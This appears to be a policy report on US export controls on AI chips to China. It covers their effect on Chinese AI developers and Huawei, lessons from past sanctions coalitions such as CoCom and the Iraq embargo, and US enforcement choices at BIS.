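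Developers' release schedules offer more direct evidence, although much of it comes from anonymous sources. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that rents most of its compute and prefers foreign suppliers, usually releases a major model every six months. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Moonshot expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centres. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive around the middle of 2027. A rival, Zhipu (also called Z.AI), missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5. One insider said the new limits on renting could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

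These delays are due partly to the controls and partly to American companies getting better at blocking distillation, which Chinese developers have used to train their models on the outputs of stronger American ones. The insider partly blamed these safeguards for Zhipu's delay. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that limits on distillation would affect intermediate releases sooner, while limits on renting computing power would mostly affect the large training runs behind new flagship models.

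Chinese models are closer to American ones than China's compute would suggest. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a gap of six to seven months between two leading models and says it could grow to nine. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that about 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and 10% to China. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, a sevenfold difference equals more than two years of growth. Chinese developers have evidently made up some of the difference through distillation, renting compute and more efficient designs. Zhipu, for example, says its GLM-5.4 performs like models three or four times its size. Restricting chips therefore slows model development less than it reduces compute.

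The quality of the available chips matters as well as their number. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) describes shortages of advanced capacity while incompatible software and poor coordination leave some weaker Chinese data centres partly idle. China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have bought Nvidia workstation chips, which suit simpler tasks. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but according to Epoch AI, the company could not complete the training run and went back to Nvidia.

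Shortages also limit how many customers a developer can serve. In July 2026 Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers to its Kimi K3 model because demand had outgrown its compute (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). China Money Network estimates China's domestic supply in 2026 at 3.5 million AI chips and demand at more than five million. China's largest data centres are also small by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

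The November rule on renting seems to have had a quick effect. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that Asian data centres now have spare capacity. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, told AFP that the rule and the crackdown on distillation together amount to a "total lockdown" in the short term. But the founder of a company that builds AI into educational products said businesses like his had barely noticed, because few of them train their own models. Both comments appear in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

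### Stockpiles and Chinese-made chips

These effects change as the target adapts. Cappiello (2010), in *Minding the Gap*, finds that changes in Western export controls in the 1960s led to corresponding changes in Soviet technology policy. China has adapted partly by stockpiling. Before the December 2024 controls took effect, its companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026.

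Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It expects the 2026 chips to provide as much computing power as about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100 equivalents it expects from Nvidia. The Huawei estimate depends on where the company gets its memory.

| Huawei chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
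| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of these chips need foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. Half use a slower kind of memory, which gives the 950PR less than half the memory bandwidth of the 950DT. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese manufacturer yet makes HBM in volume and that Huawei has not named the source of its own. Forecasts of Huawei's output therefore depend partly on guesses about its memory supply.

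China's leading contract chipmaker, SMIC, is the other constraint. Without ASML's best machines, it fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does for Nvidia's newest chips, according to Epoch AI. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that SMIC aims to increase its most advanced production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 silicon wafers a month, but it gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC.

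### Whether the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Jensen Huang has long argued that restrictions on Nvidia help its Chinese competitors, and recent events support part of his case. Tom's Hardware reports him saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI accelerators has fallen to zero, although that cannot include smuggled or rented chips. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) describes Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon taking over much of the business. DeepSeek designed its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run on Huawei chips.

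Developers' move from Nvidia's software to Huawei's may outlast the controls. For years, developers have built their systems around CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Each one that switches to Huawei's equivalent finds faults that Huawei can fix, which makes it easier for others to switch. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

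Defenders of the controls answer that limits on production, rather than demand, hold Huawei back. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* points to the restrictions on chipmaking tools, which have also slowed CXMT, China's main memory manufacturer. The think tank IFP wants stricter enforcement of the HBM controls for the same reason.

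China's policy also protects Huawei from Nvidia. Epoch AI notes that China restricted imports of the H20 when the United States allowed sales of it again in July 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* says that Beijing generally discourages purchases of American AI chips but made official exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent in 2026. Chinese regulators are now questioning whether companies need Nvidia's next workstation chip, although buyers have reportedly ordered more than two million. If Washington lifted its controls, Beijing would probably still reserve part of the market for Huawei. Huang's supporters can reply that Beijing might be less protective if Washington had not shown that it could cut off supplies.

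The two sides are partly discussing different controls. Restrictions on finished chips send customers to Huawei, while restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory limit how much it can make for them. While Huawei has more orders than it can fill, another customer adds little to its output that year. But higher prices and guaranteed demand can still pay for new factories, so the effect Huang describes should grow over time.

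Huawei's production would replace only part of the compute that the controls keep out of China, even if the controls had caused all of that production. US officials had approved nearly 900,000 American chips for China by May 2026. If most of those chips were as fast as an H200, together they would provide about as much compute as Huawei's entire output for 2026.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028 if it uses only Chinese HBM, barely more than in 2026 and about 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers would raise its output to 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei may do better. According to HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*, it said in September that its next chip would be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. Paul Triolo, a consultant who spoke to VOA,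 calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

In its most optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI puts Huawei's output in 2030 at 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but six to nine times all the compute in China at the end of 2025. The controls could therefore preserve an American lead for years without keeping China below any fixed level of compute.

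## Judging whether the coalition will hold

Since Huawei is short of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines and South Korean memory, any of those three governments could undo much of the controls' effect by letting its companies sell freely to China. An American lead meant to last for years depends on all three restricting sales for just as long.

### Why partners drift away

Every member of a sanctions coalition gives up some trade, and a member that starts selling again profits from the restraint of the others. Suppose ten countries can each supply 20 machines a year and the target wants 50. While all ten are selling, competition keeps the price close to cost. If nine stop, the tenth can sell everything it makes at a higher price, because the target has no other supplier. The reward for leaving therefore grows with the size of the coalition. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement,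 and Multilateral Sanctions*, adds that a larger coalition is harder to monitor and depends less on each member.

The American grain embargo on the Soviet Union lost the support of other exporters in this way. President Carter announced it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and eight days later Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community, none of which approved of the invasion, promised not to take advantage of it. Within days the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25% more than the market price, and Argentina pulled out. Australia and Canada then also sold more. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain in 1980, and President Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office.

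Drezner distinguishes this kind of backsliding by governments from smuggling by private traders, because the two need different remedies. Inspections and prosecutions can keep smuggling manageable, but they do nothing about a government that openly changes its policy. Threats work little better, since a coalition that has just lost a member has little desire for a second trade dispute. A wavering government needs compensation, or confidence that the others are not about to leave.

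### How a leading sender binds its partners

Usually one state leads and the others would rather let it bear the cost. Lisa Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, argues that the leader wins their cooperation by linking sanctions to something else they care about, through a threat or a side payment such as aid. This works only if the partners believe the leader will follow through.

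The country leading a coalition can make its commitment more believable by raising its own "audience costs", the embarrassment and lost trust it would suffer by backing out. It can work through an international institution, where breaking a promise damages more than a single policy, or choose sanctions that visibly hurt its own economy. Martin studied 99 cases since 1945 and found that costly sanctions went together with high levels of cooperation.

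It is less certain that accepting high costs causes other countries to join. A government may accept high costs because the offence is grave, and a grave offence would bring in partners anyway. Martin's predictions of how many countries will join are also very imprecise, with margins of error wide enough to include a single country.

Drezner's results are more awkward for anyone building a coalition. Researchers had repeatedly found that sanctions with more international support were no more successful than others, and sometimes less so. Drezner tested several explanations on 110 cases from the data set of Hufbauer and colleagues. Senders had no help in 61 of these cases and significant cooperation in only ten. Success depended on whether an international organisation had called for the sanctions or enforced them. Cooperation was not concentrated in the hardest disputes, which would have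 been the simplest explanation for the earlier findings.

The table shows the size of the target's concessions implied by his estimates, compared with the concessions a sender would get acting alone. The units are arbitrary, so only the order and the relative gaps are meaningful.

| Cooperation from other states | Without an institution | With an institution |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | −0.59 | −0.16 |
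| Modest | −1.19 | +0.16 |
| Significant | −1.78 | +0.48 |

Drezner's explanation is that a target facing a loose coalition waits because it expects the coalition to break up. It has less reason to wait out a single determined sender.

These estimates compare targets that suffered equal economic damage, so they slightly understate how well loose coalitions do. More partners usually do more damage, and damage helps to produce concessions. Accounting for this extra damage offsets only about a quarter of the loss. The advantage of an institution over acting alone is much less certain, because it is small, appears only when cooperation is at least modest, and rests on 24 cases.

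This finding is less discouraging for chip controls because it concerns concessions, and the controls demand none. In the same data, the target's losses averaged about 1% of national product when a sender acted alone and 3.3% when there was significant cooperation, even without an institution. A loose coalition can constrain a target reasonably well while it holds, but there is a danger that it will break up.

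The type of institution probably matters too. Cato Unbound's *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute to the Success* (2014) argues that small organisations such as the EU should get more cooperation from their members than the UN does.

### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

The Security Council is the strongest institution available because it can bind every state, but its coalitions have still eroded. In each of these three cases, much depended on whether the procedure let the measure continue or made it lapse if the Council could not agree.

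The embargo on Iraq had no end date, so lifting it required a new resolution, which the United States or Britain could veto. By the mid-1990s Russia, China and France wanted it relaxed. Iraq owed Russia billions of dollars, and companies from all three countries were negotiating for Iraqi oil fields. Drezner's 2011 review describes the three countries' frustration at being unable to change measures they had once approved. All three abstained on important Iraq resolutions in 1997 and 1999, and in 2000 Russia and France let flights go to Baghdad without waiting for the Council's permission. Meanwhile, Iraq's neighbours were openly buying billions of dollars of its oil.

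The embargo therefore remained formally in force while support for it declined. A narrower restriction reunited the Council, at least briefly. In May 2002 it voted unanimously to let most civilian goods through and focus on a list of items with possible military uses. Drezner regards targeted sanctions generally as a similar compromise, because they let reluctant members cooperate with the United States without giving up lucrative trade. However, he finds no systematic evidence that they win more concessions from the target.

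UN procedure let a single permanent member of the Security Council end the monitoring of sanctions on North Korea. The sanctions had no end date, but the panel of experts that monitored them needed a new mandate every year. Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024, with thirteen of the fifteen Council members in favour and China abstaining. Russia had started buying North Korean shells and missiles, and the panel had begun to report on that trade. That October, eleven states, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its first report, published in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. Russia and China cannot veto the new team, but it has no UN mandate and they take no part in it.

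The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a way around vetoes. If a party to the agreement complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025. Russia and China proposed a delay but got only four votes, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. Russia and China declared the snapback legally void, and in October they joined Iran in saying that the resolution behind it had expired.

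The split in the Council has not healed since. Peez's *The Growing Transatlantic Sanctions Divide* describes deep rifts there in 2026. The Western side has also become less consistent. In mid-May 2026, after the American and Israeli war against Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the United States issued temporary waivers for purchases of Russian oil and even Iranian oil. The Russian waiver in particular frustrated European governments that were still trying to hold down Russia's income.

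The snapback produced the intended legal result, but two of the countries whose compliance mattered most rejected it. A procedure that prevents a dissenting country from ending a restriction still cannot make that country enforce it.

### Why CoCom lasted for 45 years

CoCom had a weaker legal basis than any of these, with no treaty behind it, and it met somewhat secretly in Paris. By the end, its 17 members included most of NATO, plus Japan and Australia. They agreed on lists of restricted goods. A member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask the others for an exception, but any of them could refuse it.

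CoCom probably lasted mainly because its members feared the Soviet Union and relied on American protection. It dissolved in March 1994, soon after that threat had gone. Its membership was also well chosen, because it included most of the countries that could make the controlled goods and excluded those that wanted the controls to fail. The United States could also penalize countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, in the early years by withholding aid and later by limiting their access to American technology.

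CoCom also relaxed its controls under pressure. European governments wanted more trade with the East than the United States did, and they got the lists cut heavily in 1954 and 1958. In 1957 Britain abandoned the stricter list that applied to China, and other members followed. This was backsliding of the kind Drezner describes, but it was limited to controls that the Europeans had never thought worthwhile, and the core of the list survived.

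The worst quarrel came when the United States tried to go further than its partners. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, including companies that only used American designs under licence. European governments told their companies to honour the contracts, and pointed out that Reagan had resumed American grain sales to the Soviet Union the year before. In *Coercive cooperation*, Martin notes that American firms lobbied Congress heavily against the measures, which made the threat of a trade war with Europe hard to believe. The administration backed down within months. The wider technology controls, which Martin treats as a separate case study, went on for another twelve years.

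The Toshiba–Kongsberg affair tested whether CoCom's members would punish their own companies. In 1983 a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba began delivering large computer-controlled milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad, and the Norwegian state-owned company Kongsberg supplied the control units. The machines could shape quieter submarine propellers, but the export papers described them as simpler machines that CoCom allowed. An employee of a Japanese trading company reported the sale to CoCom in late 1985, but Japan's trade ministry at first accepted the seller's denial. Japanese police did not arrest two of the subsidiary's executives until 1987, under strong American pressure.

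Japan then raised the maximum prison sentence for such exports from three years to five, and Norway passed a new export control law. The US Congress still barred the two companies most directly involved from the American market for three years. Experts disagree about how much harm the machines did, since Soviet submarines were already becoming quieter. The response mattered more to the coalition than the leak, because two allied governments that had failed to check their own exporters made their laws stricter.

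### The states a chip coalition needs

Chip controls have a membership problem similar to CoCom's, but no equivalent body to coordinate them. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, works by consensus and includes Russia, which can therefore block its decisions. The United States has instead made separate arrangements with each government or applied its own law to foreign companies. Chip controls have fewer essential partners than most sanctions coalitions, but several of them are almost irreplaceable, so a single departure could do more damage than Argentina's did in 1980.

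| State | What it controls | What it gains by cooperating | What it stands to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's machines for printing circuit patterns | Access to the American parts in those machines | Part of ASML's Chinese business, about 20% of its sales |
| Japan | Much of the other chipmaking equipment | American protection, and slower Chinese competitors | Sales to China, and supplies that China could cut off |
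| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory | American permission to equip its companies' factories in China | Memory sales, and possibly those factories |
| Taiwan | Production of nearly all advanced AI chips | Lower American tariffs and support against China | Some sales, and a further worsening of relations with Beijing |
| Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand | Transit routes and data centres | Easier access to American chips | Chinese tenants and re-export trade |

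**The Netherlands** has its own controls and has tightened them repeatedly, most recently in April 2025, when it began to require licences for more measuring and inspection equipment. It objects to the proposed US Match Act, which could, without Dutch consent, restrict the sale and servicing of ASML's older "immersion" machines. Dutch ministers had made two trips to Washington about the bill by June 2026, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026).

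By November the Dutch government had formally rejected the bill, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government considered the bill's reach unacceptable between partners. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that he was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill. If it passed, the Netherlands would ask the United States not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU.

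Sjoerdsma also complained that the United States sells advanced AI chips to China while asking its allies for tighter controls, saying, "That doesn't add up." Global Times, a Chinese state outlet with an obvious interest in the dispute, carried the remark in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, but it comes from the Dutch news agency ANP. Europeans made the same complaint about grain in 1982. In Martin's terms, the United States, as the leading sender, has stopped bearing the visible cost that made its commitment believable.

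**Japan** has required licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, and the Match Act would put it under the same pressure as the Netherlands. It is more exposed than the Netherlands to Chinese retaliation. In January 2026, during a dispute about Taiwan, China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan for military purposes. Although the dispute was not about chips, Japanese officials saw how China could retaliate if they tightened chip controls.

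**South Korea** cooperates mainly because American law applies to its companies. The American memory controls of December 2024 cover high-bandwidth memory made in South Korea because its production depends on American technology. Samsung and SK Hynix also run large factories in China that need American equipment. In 2025 the United States withdrew their standing permission to import it, then granted licences for 2026 only. The risk of losing these licences puts strong pressure on South Korea, but it gives the country no say in the rules, and a government that cooperates only under threat has little reason to look for violations.

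**Taiwan** has moved furthest towards the American position. In June 2025 it put Huawei and SMIC under its own export controls (CNN, 2025). In May 2026 its prosecutors asked a court to detain three people accused of using forged documents to smuggle out Nvidia chips. The Next Web's *Taiwan moves to detain three over alleged illegal high-end AI server exports* calls this the island's first formal crackdown of this kind.

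On 24 August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two people from Super Micro. According to Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. The other 56 never left Taiwan. Prosecutors want the maximum five-year sentence for four of the defendants.

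The charges show that Taiwan's cooperation was still incomplete. Sending AI chips to China without permission was not a crime there, so prosecutors relied on breach of trust, forgery and, for three defendants, embezzlement, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026). Such charges work when a smuggler has lied to a supplier, but would be of little use against a seller who was open about the destination.

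In October Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said that Taiwan would put AI servers and the most advanced chips on its control list, which would make shipping them to China a crime, but he gave no date. The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China* quotes him linking the plan to commitments in Taiwan's 2026 trade agreement with the United States, which also cut American tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15%. This is a nearly pure case of Martin's issue linkage, with the usual weakness that Taiwan would have less reason to keep its commitments if a later American government raised the tariffs again.

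**The transit states** have the weakest motives to help. Singapore has no law against exporting AI chips to China, so it charged suspected smugglers with fraud and money laundering, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. Malaysia began requiring permits for exports and transit of American AI chips in July 2025, and later that year agreed in a trade deal to match American restrictions. It is unclear how far it has done so, according to SendTech Times.

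The United States stopped waiting for them when it imposed its licence requirement in November 2026. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia went further and told its manufacturing partners to halt server shipments to all four countries. These measures should reduce diversion whatever local officials do, but they also penalise honest buyers. One adviser quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* expects new projects with Chinese links to be delayed by months, and says that uncertainty about deliveries is holding up finance. Governments would have more reason to cooperate if they could get the licence requirement lifted by passing and enforcing their own controls.

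### Telling erosion from ordinary quarrels

Public protest is a poor warning sign that a coalition will collapse. CoCom's members argued for most of its existence, while the grain coalition collapsed within days of a friendly joint statement. So far the Dutch have protested about who decides on Dutch exports, but they continue to enforce their own controls. A more worrying sign would be Dutch officials granting licences that they used to refuse, or no longer adding new equipment to their list as the technology changed.

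A better sign is whether smugglers or governments are doing the trading. A coalition can be strong despite smuggling, and a rise in prosecutions may mean that the coalition is getting stronger. When governments start to trade openly, as Argentina did with grain and Iraq's neighbours did with oil, other members can see that there is no penalty for leaving. By this measure, the chip coalition is fairly strong. The allied governments have mostly added restrictions since 2025, and Taiwan began prosecuting smugglers before it had a law designed for the purpose.

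The coalition's weak point is the conduct of its leading sender, the United States. Every partner can cite American waivers and licences to argue for an exception of its own, and the partners have started to do so. They also have a newer reason to see themselves as possible targets of American restrictions. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and recommends that such countries negotiate guarantees and develop alternatives.

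Monitoring can also fail before a coalition does. Russia closed the North Korea panel while the sanctions remained in force, so the legal texts alone would have shown no change. The equivalent for chips would be a host government delaying American site visits or an ally no longer sharing customs data. Either could happen quietly, probably well before any government announced that it was leaving.

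## Deciding which violations to pursue

Officials do not pursue every violation they learn about. They pass over some because they have too few investigators. They tolerate others to protect a country whose help they need, or as part of a bargain with the target or with companies at home. A bigger enforcement budget solves only the staffing problem, so anyone proposing one needs to know why officials are holding back.

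### Too few investigators

In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had about 150 criminal investigators to police exports of every kind of controlled American good, from chips to machine tools. According to the *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), BIS field agents handled 23 cases each on average, while agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations handled 6 to 10. BIS had 12 export control officers abroad. In one year it completed over 1,440 checks in 60 countries on how foreign buyers were using American goods.

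BIS has grown since then, but its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and asked for more than twice as much money (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*).

| BIS's enforcement unit | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

The administration wants $450 million for the whole of BIS in 2027, according to *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026). A spending bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) includes the full amount, but it is not yet law. For 2026, BIS asked for $303 million and got $235 million.

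If each of BIS's 150 investigators had 23 cases, the agency had about 3,450 open cases. Adding the 193 agents it requested in 2025 would have cut the load to about ten cases each, the top of the FBI's range, if the number of cases stayed the same. But new agents would probably find new cases, given the flow of chips through Southeast Asia.

Kessler also points to rising fines, from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But fines were unusually low in 2024. BIS had fined the disk-drive maker Seagate alone $300 million in 2023. The recent settlements Kessler lists concern chipmaking equipment, design software and car electronics, and were paid by large companies with business in the United States to protect. The government has relied more on criminal charges than on fines to pursue chip smugglers. By November 2026 it had charged 17 people in six investigations, according to Business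 Today.

An agency this short of staff should start with the largest schemes. Two cases account for nearly 90% of the chips in the public allegations that Epoch AI collected, so an agent who stops one such scheme does more than dozens who pursue brokers with a few chips each. But the largest schemes also tend to involve important companies and foreign governments, which officials may have other reasons to leave alone.

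### Countries the sender needs

Iraq sold oil to Jordan openly for more than a decade, for reasons unrelated to the number of inspectors. Jordan depended on cheap Iraqi oil and had lost its Gulf suppliers after declining to join the war against Iraq. In 1991 it told the UN committee overseeing the sanctions that it would keep importing the oil. The committee "took note" of this without approving the trade or stopping it.

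Turkey had a similar claim. The embargo had cost it the fees from Iraq's main export pipeline and much of its border trade, and American and British aircraft patrolled northern Iraq from a Turkish base. American law banned aid to countries that broke the embargo, but successive presidents waived the ban for Jordan and Turkey, citing the national interest.

According to the Volcker inquiry, oil sales to these two countries brought Iraq about $6.8 billion, or 53% of its illicit income. The better-known surcharges and kickbacks under the Oil-for-Food Programme brought in 14%. Even perfect policing of the programme would therefore have left Iraq with most of its illicit income.

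There was a reasonable case for tolerating the trade, because Jordan's economy might have collapsed without the oil and losing the Turkish base would have weakened the military pressure on Iraq. But the United States and its partners could have paid for Jordan to buy oil elsewhere, or made Jordan's payments go through the UN account. Either would have cost them money. Staying silent avoided any immediate expense but made it harder to refuse the next country. After Syria began importing Iraqi oil by pipeline, it promised US Secretary of State Colin Powell in 2001 that it would put the trade under UN control. It never did, and its purchases eventually supplied about a quarter of Iraq's illicit income.

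The nearest parallel for chips is TSMC, which made dies for Huawei in breach of the rules. In *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*, from a February 2026 hearing, Huizenga called this the worst violation of export controls in American history and complained that TSMC had still not been penalized. The investigation may be slow, but American officials also have good reason to treat leniently a company that makes nearly all the advanced chips their country uses.

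Washington is taking a harder line with smaller partners. Under the November 2026 rule on renting chips, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them or blacklist their companies, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the Iraq sanctions are a guide, Washington will use these threats mostly against countries it can offend without much harm to itself.

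### Bargains over chrome, rare earths and worldwide licences

The United States voted for the UN's trade ban on Rhodesia and then passed a law to break it. The ban had cut American companies off from a major source of chrome, a metal used to make stainless steel. They turned to the Soviet Union, which charged considerably more. Two American companies with mines in Rhodesia, Union Carbide and Foote Mineral, lobbied Congress for relief.

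Senator Harry Byrd Jr. of Virginia gave them a national security argument. His amendment to a 1971 defence law stopped the president from banning imports of a strategic material from a non-communist country while the United States was importing the same material from communist ones. It did not mention Rhodesia, but chrome was the obvious case. From January 1972 American companies could lawfully import Rhodesian chrome, ferrochrome and nickel, even though UN sanctions forbade it.

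The security argument was weak, because the government's stockpile held more chrome than officials thought they needed. A federal appeals court agreed that the amendment disregarded American obligations under the UN Charter, but ruled that Congress had the power to disregard them. Congress repealed the amendment in March 1977 at President Carter's urging. By then steelmakers had a process that could use lower-grade ore from other countries, so they had less reason to object.

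The chrome trade was small compared with what Rhodesia moved through South Africa. It probably did more harm to American diplomacy than to the sanctions themselves, since American officials could hardly press other governments about violations when Congress had made the chrome trade legal.

The United States suspended its rule on affiliates as part of a bargain with China, the rule's target. The Entity List names companies individually, so a listed company could buy through a subsidiary that was not on it. On 30 September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company that listed companies own by half or more. Six weeks later it suspended this rule for a year (Federal Register, 2025). In exchange, China suspended its restrictions on exports of rare earths, the metals that many magnets and electronic parts require. BIS has since prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027, the new end date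 of the two countries' trade truce, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would spare companies only 245 licence applications. That figure understates what the United States gave up, because many sellers would have dropped a customer instead of applying. The United States did get something valuable in return, and the rule will take effect again automatically unless BIS postpones it. But Beijing has learned that it can get a new American restriction suspended within six weeks by threatening rare-earth supplies, and it has every reason to try this again.

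The government gave up enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, the worldwide licence rule of January 2025, without getting any comparable concession in return. It then left the rule's text in the regulations for another eighteen months.

Leaving it there caused confusion about which other controls still applied. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) explains that BIS had moved an existing requirement, covering Chinese-owned companies abroad, into the same part of the regulations as the new rule, so an exporter could believe that BIS had stopped enforcing both. BIS took a year to correct this. Even then, it let genuine data-centre operators keep using chips they already had if they were otherwise following the rules. Legis1 (2026) reports that Huizenga challenged Kessler over this allowance, which appeared to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips obtained through smuggling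 or loopholes. Repealing the rule promptly and restating the older requirement the same day would have avoided most of the trouble.

### The long wait over Megaspeed

BIS added the cloud company Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, seventeen months after inspecting Megaspeed's site in Singapore. These were BIS's first additions to the list since October 2025, according to the Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The Justice Department took over the criminal side of the investigation after the inspection but has announced no charges, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

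A shortage of investigators does not convincingly explain the delay. Listing a company takes much less work than prosecuting it, and BIS needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company is acting against American security or foreign policy interests. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months but that Commerce "has the pen", according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). Investigators sometimes hold off on listing a suspect to avoid alerting it, but they had already interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive.

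Diplomacy explains the timing better. BIS added no companies for about thirteen of the seventeen months, and Legis1 connects this freeze with the trade truce between the United States and China. The truce does not explain the summer of 2025, which came before it.

Some members of Congress suspect that Nvidia influenced the case, and Democratic lawmakers have opened an inquiry into how much influence it had. According to the *New York Times*, as cited by the conservative site RedState, Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the Commerce investigators in August 2025, after they had declined a meeting, and the Justice Department later asked the investigators to pause their work. This sequence does not prove that the lawyer's contact led to the request. Commerce says its agents followed procedure.

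In the meantime the government relied on Nvidia, which put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025. A supplier can stop its own sales without waiting for officials to agree, but its decision does not bind other sellers. By contrast, anyone supplying American goods to a company on the Entity List needs a licence. Chris McGuire, a former US official at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia cut it off, and asked whether Nvidia's ban had covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries.

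Singapore was apparently more eager to pursue the case than one might expect of a transit state. RedState reports that Singaporean authorities asked for American help in tracing server shipments, and that two people familiar with the case described Washington's cooperation as limited. Sending more American inspectors to Singapore would not solve the problem of limited cooperation from Washington.

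### The chips that BIS approved for China

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published data on licences to sell AI chips to China. Companies had applied to send 3.4 million Nvidia H200s and AMD MI325Xs between December 2025 and May 2026. BIS approved 879,868 of them, about 26%, across 21 licence applications, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon lists all four as companies linked to the Chinese military, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

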